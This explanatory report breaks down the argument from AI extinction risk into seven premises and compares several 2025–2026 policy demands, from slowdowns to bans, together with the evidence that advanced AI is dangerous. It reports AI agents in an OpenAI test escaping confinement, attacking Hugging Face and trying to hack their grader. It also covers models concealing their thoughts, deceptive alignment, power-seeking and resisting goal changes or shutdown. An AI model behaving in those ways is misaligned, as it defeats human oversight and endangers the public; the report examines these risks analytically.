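# The Argument from Human Survival to Urgent Action on AI

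## The argument and its seven premises

The survival argument is a family of arguments that start from a risk that artificial intelligence (AI) ends humanity and conclude that people have a duty to act now. This report uses the name for convenience because proponents have no common one. Newspapers present the argument in about one sentence: experts say AI could kill everyone, so governments must slow or stop it. In BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), for example, two researchers, one of whom had just left the AI company Anthropic, warn of extinction, and members of Congress call for action a few lines later. Campaigners shorten the argument just as much. The campaign group ControlAI's web page *What is AI Extinction Risk?* opens with the fears of prominent scientists and soon moves to the demand that "we must prohibit" the development of superintelligent AI.

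The one-sentence version of the argument leaves out steps that a reader might dispute. Someone may believe that the experts are sincerely worried and still think that the machines they fear are a century away, or that a ban would fail. The full argument has seven premises, which rely on four terms.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. Extinction means that every human dies, so a war whose survivors could never rebuild would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of an AI system beyond human control that could use robots to make and spread new pathogens because people are an obstacle to its goals. He stresses that this fear does not concern current systems.

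Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A single system that outdid the best chemists, programmers, generals and diplomats at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not. The definition doesn't require consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini suggest that "supercapability" would be a better word, because the danger depends only on skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power. They add that large numbers of systems might make up for lesser ability, since software is easy to copy and many capable systems could gain a great deal of power if they cooperated.

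Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers or users intend. Bales and colleagues illustrate a failure of alignment with a boat-racing video game. The developers wanted a system that won races but rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed close enough. The trained system steered its boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely. The training had worked correctly, but the developers had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

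### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Much of the public debate conflates different outcomes. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny; and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people fairly free in their personal lives. They count loss of control alone as survival and the other three as failures to survive. The usual definition of existential risk is broader because it includes any permanent and severe loss of control over the future. They note that the more strictly doom is defined, the lower its probability.

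The predicted routes to catastrophe also differ. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, on a machine that is indifferent to people and "wipes us out" while pursuing some other goal with resources that humans use. It also quotes Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", in which many social systems each drift away from human influence. This second route need not involve violent deaths. Evidence that firms and ministries are handing decisions to software therefore supports a forecast of lost control but gives very little support to a forecast of engineered plague.

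Surveys seldom distinguish extinction from disempowerment. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers three versions of a question, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10% may mean 9% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse, and the answer doesn't show which. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for an audience at Harvard University and kept the ambiguity.

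Some writers are stricter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and civilizational collapse as separate endpoints, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill "all or almost all humans". The difference between "all" and "almost all" matters greatly to anyone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future, because a few thousand survivors might rebuild.

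### The seven premises

1. People can build AI far more capable than humans, perhaps soon (the capability premise).
2. Such AI could kill everyone or permanently remove human control (the danger premise).
3. The chance of that outcome is too large to ignore (the probability premise).
4. That outcome would be worse than almost any other (the value premise).
5. A chance of that size of an outcome that bad obliges people to reduce it (the duty premise).
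6. Waiting for better evidence may forfeit the chance to act (the urgency premise).
7. The action demanded would lower the risk at an acceptable cost (the remedy premise).

Conclusion: those who can take that action ought to take it now.

Philosophers have mostly formalised only parts of this argument. Cappelen and colleagues analyse one with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Its conclusion is a forecast, with no claim about what anyone ought to do. Formalising opponents' arguments is useful too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one in which AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, which people have reason to remedy anyway, so AI takeover scenarios deserve few resources of their own. Numbering the steps makes it clear that the argument depends almost entirely on the last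 one, from "we should fix human frailty anyway" to "little else needs funding", which the paper itself marks as open to debate.

The survival argument needs each of its first three premises, which together concern the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. That chance equals the chance that someone builds such AI multiplied by the chance that it then causes the catastrophe. With invented figures of 50% and 10%, the product is 5%. Without the capability premise, the first factor is zero. Cappelen and colleagues call this case a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop progress, and they note that it requires very little of anyone. Without the danger premise, the second factor is zero, and a superintelligence that reliably did as people intended would be a reason to hurry. The probability premise is also needed because the other two establish only that superintelligence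 can be built and could cause a catastrophe, which would be true even if the chance were one in a trillion.

Without the value premise, which says that the outcome would be bad, the forecast is not a warning. This premise is more open to dispute for loss of control than for everyone's death, because a person might expect AI systems to end up governing and think that people would live better as a result.

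The duty premise is distinct from the value premise, though it can seem like part of it and so is easy to overlook. I may agree that a distant volcano could bury a city, and that this would be dreadful, without agreeing that I must pay to move the inhabitants. The argument also requires that somebody have a duty to act, and that this duty be strong enough to outweigh whatever they give up.

Without the premise of urgency, the duty remains, but people can fulfil it by studying the problem and waiting. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, grants that building superintelligence before solving alignment would be extremely risky, but says there is "plenty of time". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving states the opposite view in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions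 Until It's Too Late* (2026).

Anthropic is the clearest example of someone who accepts most of the argument but resists the remedy. According to Geo News, the company dropped a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. It reasoned that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. If that is right, a demand that Anthropic stop unilaterally fails even if the other six premises are true.

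### Why evidence about AI yields no duty

Experiments on AI systems can provide evidence about whether people can build superintelligence, how it would behave and how likely a disaster is, but they cannot show that extinction is bad or that anyone must make sacrifices to prevent it. As David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, no "ought" follows from purely descriptive premises. The value and duty premises are moral claims, so anyone defending the conclusion has to give moral arguments for them.

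Evidence about AI cannot settle the moral questions in the argument. Two officials who believe the same forecast of extinction risk will disagree about how much to spend on reducing it if one counts only the deaths of people now alive and the other also counts every generation that would never exist. Further tests of an AI model will not resolve that disagreement. A third official might agree with either of them about which losses count and still think that a government may not forbid lawful research because of a small chance of extinction. Likewise, opponents of the argument cannot infer from an AI model's disappointing performance that nobody owes future people anything.

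Moral judgement also enters into premises that look factual. Calling a risk "too large to ignore" requires a threshold for how much risk to tolerate. Whether an action would lower the risk at all is a factual matter, but calling its cost "acceptable" requires deciding to whom it must be acceptable. The support of eminent computer scientists is therefore some evidence about capability and danger, but hardly any about duty, where they have no special expertise.

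Moving from the forecast to urgent action requires a rule for when to act. One candidate is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before it has been scientifically established. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, applies the principle to their forecast from a decision-maker's standpoint. The rule is a moral and practical claim that needs its own defence.

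### Three conclusions of rising strength

The conclusion speaks of "that action", and people fill the blank very differently.

The mildest demand is more safety work and regulation. Russell wants a licensing regime like those for aviation and medicine. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes a bill that would make developers build a human-activated "kill switch" into their systems. Modest premises can be enough to justify such measures. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that the percentages people attach to doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable, but he also urged governments to regulate. A licensing rule that imposes little burden is worth having even if the risk is small, and the lesser harms it prevents may be enough to justify it.

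A stronger demand is to slow the pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The case for slowing down requires a firmer urgency premise, because time gained now has to be worth more than time gained later, when researchers may know better how to use it. It also requires a remedy that binds competitors, since otherwise slowing down only changes who is in front.

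The strongest demand is to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The claim that AI "could kill everyone" is barely enough to support this demand. The danger premise has to be closer to "nobody yet knows how to prevent it", and the duty has to be strong enough to justify forgoing, perhaps for decades, whatever medicine and science such systems would bring. The remedy premise is the hardest to defend. Cappelen and colleagues, who have in mind a ban that protects humanity for thousands of years, say that it must be an equilibrium, an arrangement that the parties have no incentive to break, but each party has strong incentives to continue development.

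The ranking orders demands by how firmly they rule out superintelligence, and a higher-ranked demand does not always require more sacrifice. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a ban on superintelligence but does not restrict ordinary AI tools, so a person could coherently support that ban and oppose a general slowdown.

Stronger premises about the danger can also undermine the case for weaker demands. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objects to the July statement's talk of security measures and oversight. Soares objects because he thinks security measures are futile once machines start improving themselves in earnest. On that view, the danger is too great for regulation to satisfy its own remedy premise. Someone who wants a ban and someone who wants licences may then agree on no policy,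 even though both started from the same risk.

### The one-sentence ancestor

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, published a signed statement calling for efforts to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", together with work on dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

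The statement was a single sentence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long, and the preamble gave the aim as opening up discussion. The sentence assumes a risk and asserts a priority, which covers the value premise and much of the duty premise. It does not give a date for superintelligence, claim that waiting would be fatal, or name a policy. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does not supply a policy either, because governments meet pandemics with vaccines and nuclear weapons with treaties and deterrence.

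The 2023 sentence drew broad support because it committed signatories to so little. People who were building the technology could sign it without promising to stop. Mowshowitz sees a similar design in the July 2026 statement, which people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. But signing a statement endorses only what is in it. ControlAI prints the 2023 sentence and its famous signatories on the same page as its call for prohibition, though those signatures support only the claim that the risk is serious, not the ban. The Center for AI Safety describes the 2025 superintelligence statement as building on its own 2023 statement, but the remedy appears only in the later text.

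### Doubting a premise without denying it

Abbass objects to how people arrive at percentages. If the objection is correct, nobody is entitled to say either 10% or one in a million. By contrast, an unnamed senior House Democrat told Solender of the departing Anthropic researcher, "I think he's wrong", a denial that needs evidence of its own. Without rejecting the arguments or endorsing much, Bales and colleagues advise readers to take them as attempts to show plausibility, not proof, and call the main questions "unsettled". Cappelen and colleagues would put the burden on sceptics to explain how humanity survives, which seems fair only if the paper's list of ways to survive is complete.

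Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance, and disaster after it a 10% chance, can still accept the probability premise, because those doubts are already included in its 5% figure. Doubts about duty, urgency and remedy are not included, and they accumulate. If a reader gives each of these three premises an 80% chance of being true, and the three are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Such a reader finds every premise likely but may reasonably be undecided about the whole argument. Often the sensible response is to move to a milder demand, which weaker versions of the doubted premises can support.

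A doubt can also go out of date. In July 2025, the Brookings writer saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. A year later, the employees behind the July 2026 statement wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. The Brookings writer's case for waiting depended on this being far off. The writer also thought misaligned superintelligence extremely dangerous, so if automated research is close, that position moves towards the argument for urgent action.

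## Four published versions and what they demand

Four texts published between September 2025 and October 2026 use the seven premises to support four different demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want an international halt. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving wants a pause in AI development, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down. Amodei, Miotti and Irving published within three weeks of one another, just after a resignation at Anthropic drew wide public attention to the risk of extinction.

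### Near-certain death and an international halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human will die. Their claim leaves open whether anyone will build it.

A shorter statement of the reasoning comes from Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the colleagues, though the group wrote the text independently of the book. It has five steps:

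1. AI progress has no ceiling at the human level.
2. A superintelligence would very likely act in pursuit of goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

The first step is the capability premise, and the evidence for it is historical. Once computers can do a task at all, they usually go on to do it far better than people. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a favourable case because a program can play itself millions of times, with the result of each game known immediately. It is good evidence that human skill is not a natural limit, but weaker evidence about how fast AI will surpass people in work where success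 is hard to check.

The next three steps supply the danger premise and, because they include the words "very likely", the probability premise too. They support a slightly weaker claim than the book's title. If each step has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. Near-certainty requires either more probable steps or repeated attempts. If three developers each ran an independent 73% risk, the chance that at least one caused the disaster would be about 98%. But rival developers use similar methods, so their risks are not fully independent, and a safe first system might prevent later ones from being built.

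Bensinger and colleagues then go straight from the forecast to policy. They write that AI companies are building something likely to cause extinction, and that this "should motivate a rapid policy response". Their "should" relies on both the value premise and the duty premise, but they argue for neither. The omission matters little at such a high probability, because few readers need a theory of what people owe to future generations before they will try to prevent their own deaths. Someone who put the risk at one in ten thousand would have to say much more about both premises.

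The book's online companion bases its case for urgency on uncertainty about timing. The heads of AI companies predict AI researchers that outperform humans within one to four years. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares replies that he hopes they are wrong but doesn't know that they are, and that policymakers don't know either. He thinks that without a quick effort, people may plausibly get no chance to respond.

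The demand for a halt follows from the forecast. If building superintelligence would almost certainly lead to disaster, and nobody knows how to make that less likely, the only way to prevent disaster is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Audits and licences are then of little use unless they do that. Soares similarly says that measures against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism overlap a little with what superintelligence requires, but that the right solutions are quite different. The phrase "present methods" also allows for the halt to end if researchers find methods that work.

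Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts the premise that the current path leads to extinction. In an endorsement printed with the companion, he nevertheless says that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration, because progress is so fast and his own doubt may be a failure of imagination.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

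On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by 8 September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain.

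On the same day Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose departure from Anthropic prompted the alarm in Congress, explained publicly why he was leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes his accusation that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

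Evan Hubinger, a colleague who still worked at Anthropic, soon confirmed that last statement about what AI developers believe, at least for himself. He wrote that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to stoke fear. Marketing could explain why a company would claim that its product is immensely powerful, but it's hard to see what it gains from admitting that it can't yet control the next one. The estimate wasn't new either. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton had for some time put the risk at 10% to 20%.

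*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that other researchers backed Coxon's warning and the Pentagon rejected it. A day later, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the president said he had no concerns about extinction. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts instead argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Their argument requires no premise about superintelligence, and its demand is the mildest of the usual ones.

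### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September. The essay opens with the benefits of AI, which Amodei believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This matters for the remedy premise because, if AI will bring cures, each year of delay means deaths that those cures would have prevented. Anyone who asks for delay has to weigh those deaths against the ones that delay might prevent.

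Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident during testing at OpenAI, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) broke out of their confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei describes a swarm that attacked targets without being asked to, sacrificed individual members for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. The damage was minimal, but he fears that in six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI becomes more powerful.

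The danger Amodei puts a figure on is financial. Loss of control of AI systems heads his list of risks, followed by cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but his argument would still hold if extinction were impossible. This makes it easier to accept than the book's argument, and also explains why it supports less drastic action. An internet takeover is a good reason to delay a product by a year, but it would hardly justify giving up the product for good.

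The plan has three steps. In the first, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

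Evaluators make it possible to check a promise to slow down, but they do not slow anything down. The promise belongs to the second step, which depends on rivals and on the government. This fits Anthropic's earlier objection to pausing alone. So on 12 September the company bound itself only to let outsiders watch. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Unusually, Amodei argues that the same demand was premature in 2023. An open letter that year called for a pause, which he thought made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and why,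 so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

A critic could use the same reasoning to object that if time was worth more in 2026 than in 2023 because the models were better subjects for study, it might be worth still more in 2028. Amodei has to reply that recursive self-improvement may end the opportunity before then, so his demand depends more on his first concern than on the incident at OpenAI.

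He writes only briefly about duty. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes him as writing that the measures will not be easy, "but I believe we owe it to humanity to try."

### Agreement, dismissal and a demand for more

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI, and promised outside evaluators similar access to his company. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". As Berkowitz points out, Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's data centres. Agreeing publicly committed both men to little, because neither message named a limit on how fast a company may go. Still, the heads of three rival companies had now publicly accepted that AI was advancing too fast to be safe.

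President Trump had not. At his golf course in Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day, according to the commentator Grech in *Dario Is Right* (2026), he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump made two separate objections. The first, that the feared things would not happen, denies the probability premise, and evidence about AI could refute it. The second, that slowing down gives China the lead, disputes the remedy premise and would still need an answer if he came to think the danger was real.

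David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, complained from the opposite side, telling Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* that calls to slow down were very welcome but that the plans did not go far or fast enough. He wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable systems. He and Amodei agree that AI is dangerous and that the time to act is now, but they disagree about whether companies can make AI safe while continuing to improve it.

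Other critics asked who would benefit. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning that race as it prepared to sell shares. A self-interested proposal can still be correct, so these objections don't show that the danger is any smaller, but they count against any version of the plan in which the leading companies set the limits. An outside regulator would address Karpf's objection, and Anthropic's own public policy chief asked for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with power to block unsafe ones.

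### Prohibition before another warning

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on 23 September, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". "Another" implies that at least one warning has already come, and the attack on Hugging Face is the obvious candidate. Amodei had treated the same incident as a reason for more prudence. Miotti thinks the next such event may come too late to serve as a warning.

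The other premises appear in two earlier pieces. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) states the capability and danger premises together. Miotti writes that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any human, that many experts expect superintelligence within five years at the current pace, and that leading scientists warn the result could be extinction. The probability premise depends on the scientists' authority and on the lack of any known method of control, so a reader who thinks the scientists are mistaken has little other reason to accept it. Miotti adds that companies with such rapidly rising valuations will not stop by themselves. This explains why the duty falls on governments, which Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional does not explain by itself.

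TIME illustrated that article with satellite images of the ozone hole, as an example of a threat to humanity that ended when countries acted together quickly. The comparison only partly supports Miotti's argument. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers could replace them at moderate cost, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that could bring the same cures, profits and military advantages. Governments also acted after scientists had measured the hole, so the example better supports acting on a warning than acting without one.

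*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) defends the remedy by arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If that is right, a ban requires no country to sacrifice anything, and the worry that governments have strong incentives to cheat largely disappears. But the argument holds only for governments that share Miotti's view of the danger. A government that put the risk at 2% and expected to dominate the century if it won the race might well take the gamble. Ten days before the TIME essay, Trump had described the contest with China as something to be won.

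In early August the US government set up a voluntary security review of advanced AI models before their release, a much milder measure than Krueger or Miotti wanted. By mid-September the terms were still unclear, and The Times of Israel reported that industry observers were unsure how effective the review would be.

### A coin flip and a pause

Irving's essay followed on 3 October. Irving had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, served as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and then helped found the research nonprofit Resolution. Irving gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and expects what people do over the next two to ten years to decide whether that happens. The estimate is deliberately rough because several of the most basic disputes about AI's future and safety remain open.

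For the danger premise, Irving argues that a superintelligence would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, concealing thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Hacking would let the system take over computers and move between them, and persuasion would let it manipulate people into acting for it. Irving says concealing thoughts is increasingly common in the most capable models. Coordination would let agents multiply their effect. Companies deliberately train for abilities very close to all four, and the threat requires no exotic weapon, which makes it harder to dismiss as science fiction. Irving counts an AI system's motivations and human choices as separate influences on whether people survive.

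The argument then relies on the urgency premise. Irving expects the open disputes to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, so people will have to act before they are settled. A podcast episode from the same year, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, gives part of the reason. Once models pass human ability, people can no longer reliably judge their work, and the models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thinks present safety plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

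The argument does not depend heavily on Irving's 50% estimate. If the estimate fell to 10%, the disputes would be just as open and would resolve just as late, so the case for acting before then would keep most of its strength. The choice of a temporary pause also reflects the belief that safety research might succeed given time, since someone who thought alignment hopeless would have no reason to want a pause that ends.

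### The four demands compared

In the table, "argued" means the text gives reasons for a premise, "stated" means it asserts the premise, and "assumed" means it relies on the premise without defending it. The column for Yudkowsky and Soares also draws on *The Problem* and the book's online companion, and the column for Miotti also draws on the two earlier pieces.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Miotti | Irving | Amodei |
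|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Argued: no ceiling at human level | Stated: perhaps within five years | Stated: the next two to ten years decide | Stated: AI already speeds up AI research |
| Danger | Argued: wrong goals would be lethal | Stated: nobody knows how to control it | Argued: four skills would be enough | Argued: from the attack on Hugging Face |
| Probability | Near-certain if built with present methods | Stated: scientists warn of extinction | About 50% | 10–25% for a catastrophe, given elsewhere |
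| Value | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Stated: grave harms against great benefits |
| Duty | Stated | Stated, for governments | Stated | Stated, for companies and governments |
| Urgency | Argued: there may be no later chance | Stated: the next warning may be too late | Argued: disputes will resolve too late | Argued: current models repay study |
| Remedy | Stated: aggressive policy can avert disaster | Argued: a ban is in every country's interest | Assumed: a pause leaves time to change course | Argued: a year or two could greatly cut the risk |
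| Demand | International halt | Prohibition | Pause | Slower pace, with outside evaluators |

The probabilities in the table measure different things. Yudkowsky and Soares's is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, and Irving's is for everyone dying. Amodei's range, reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), is for a "catastrophic outcome", which may leave survivors. Even so, those whose estimates are near certainty have asked for a halt, while Amodei, whose range starts at one in ten, has asked for a slower pace.

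The choice of policy depends more on how far extra time would reduce the chance of disaster than on how high that chance is now. In an invented example, disaster has a 95% chance at today's pace, and two more years of safety work would bring that down to 90%. A slowdown would then achieve very little, and only a halt would help enough. If the same two years would cut the chance from 10% to 2%, they would remove four-fifths of the risk, and a halt would remove only two more percentage points while postponing every cure AI might bring. Someone who expects two years of work to cut the risk from 95% to 2% should also find a slowdown attractive, while someone who expects it to fall only from 10% to 9% has a reason to halt.

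In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November sequel that also sets out principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) argues that AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) agrees that choices can make the risk very small but thinks this would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

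## The evidence that advanced AI is dangerous

All four demands rest on the capability and danger premises, and three kinds of evidence bear on these. Trends in what AI can do support the capability premise, but they give no information about what a superintelligence would do with its abilities. Theoretical arguments are attempts to predict this from how developers train AI. Observations of current models can confirm or undermine the early steps of those arguments, but not the last ones, because no current model is a superintelligence.

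### What progress in mathematics shows

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander says that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by early October. These results make it hard to maintain that AI can only repeat what people already know.

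Extending the trend to superintelligence also assumes that computing power, data and investment keep growing, since a shortage of any of them could slow progress, and that the curve doesn't flatten first. Alexander grants that it will flatten eventually, but he sees no compelling argument for putting the plateau at any particular level, such as just below human ability. That is a good answer to someone who is sure AI will stall, but it doesn't establish that AI will far surpass us, because someone who doesn't know where the plateau is shouldn't be confident that it is far above human ability.

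The extrapolation also assumes that skill carries over from tasks with quick, reliable feedback to tasks without it. Lean marks every step of a proof as valid or invalid, so a model can try many approaches and keep what works. Bensinger and colleagues cite protein structure prediction, alongside board games, as a field where AI passed top professionals after little or no time at their level. But researchers can check a predicted structure against laboratory measurements, and nobody can check a plan to take over a country that way.

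Even if all these assumptions hold, they establish only the capability premise. A machine that proved any theorem on request, and did nothing else, would endanger few people.

### From a badly specified goal to the pursuit of power

The main theoretical argument for danger begins with reinforcement learning. In this training method, a system attempts a task without being told how to do it, receives a score, called a reward, and changes to score better next time. The boat-racing system went wrong because its developers had rewarded the wrong thing.

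Bales and colleagues describe another failure, goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when the reward is right. Researchers trained a system to collect apples in a virtual world and avoid monster attacks. The system learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were no longer useful. Training had not distinguished between a system that collects shields for protection and one that collects them for their own sake.

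According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants and pay for computing power, and being switched off would end its work. The system does not aim to rule anyone, but if its developers notice that it has the wrong goal and try to change that goal, the change would interfere with proving theorems.

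To be dangerous, a system that seeks power must also be able to get it. Bales and colleagues suggest that it could do so through disinformation campaigns, new military technology or stock market profits, and add that people might hand power over, for instance by letting AI control military drones. A powerful system that competes with people for resources or influence might disempower them to stop them from interfering, or take resources they need to live.

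Some developers may release such a system because they do not believe in the risk, and competition pushes the others to hurry. A system may also appear safe during development and become dangerous only after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well while its developers were watching, since they would otherwise correct it.

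Philosophers have criticized several parts of this argument. It relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this for intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at finding means to ends. But they argue that AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system, they say, would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

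The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises an objection that is harder to answer. Even if power helps with most possible goals, what matters is whether it helps with the goals that future systems will actually have, and human intentions and training will shape those. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, yet builders reliably produce houses. The best reply comes from the shield experiment. Developers can see how a system behaves and select for that, but they mostly can't see its goals, so they can't select for them directly. The strength of this reply depends on how well training works in practice, so argument alone is unlikely to settle the question.

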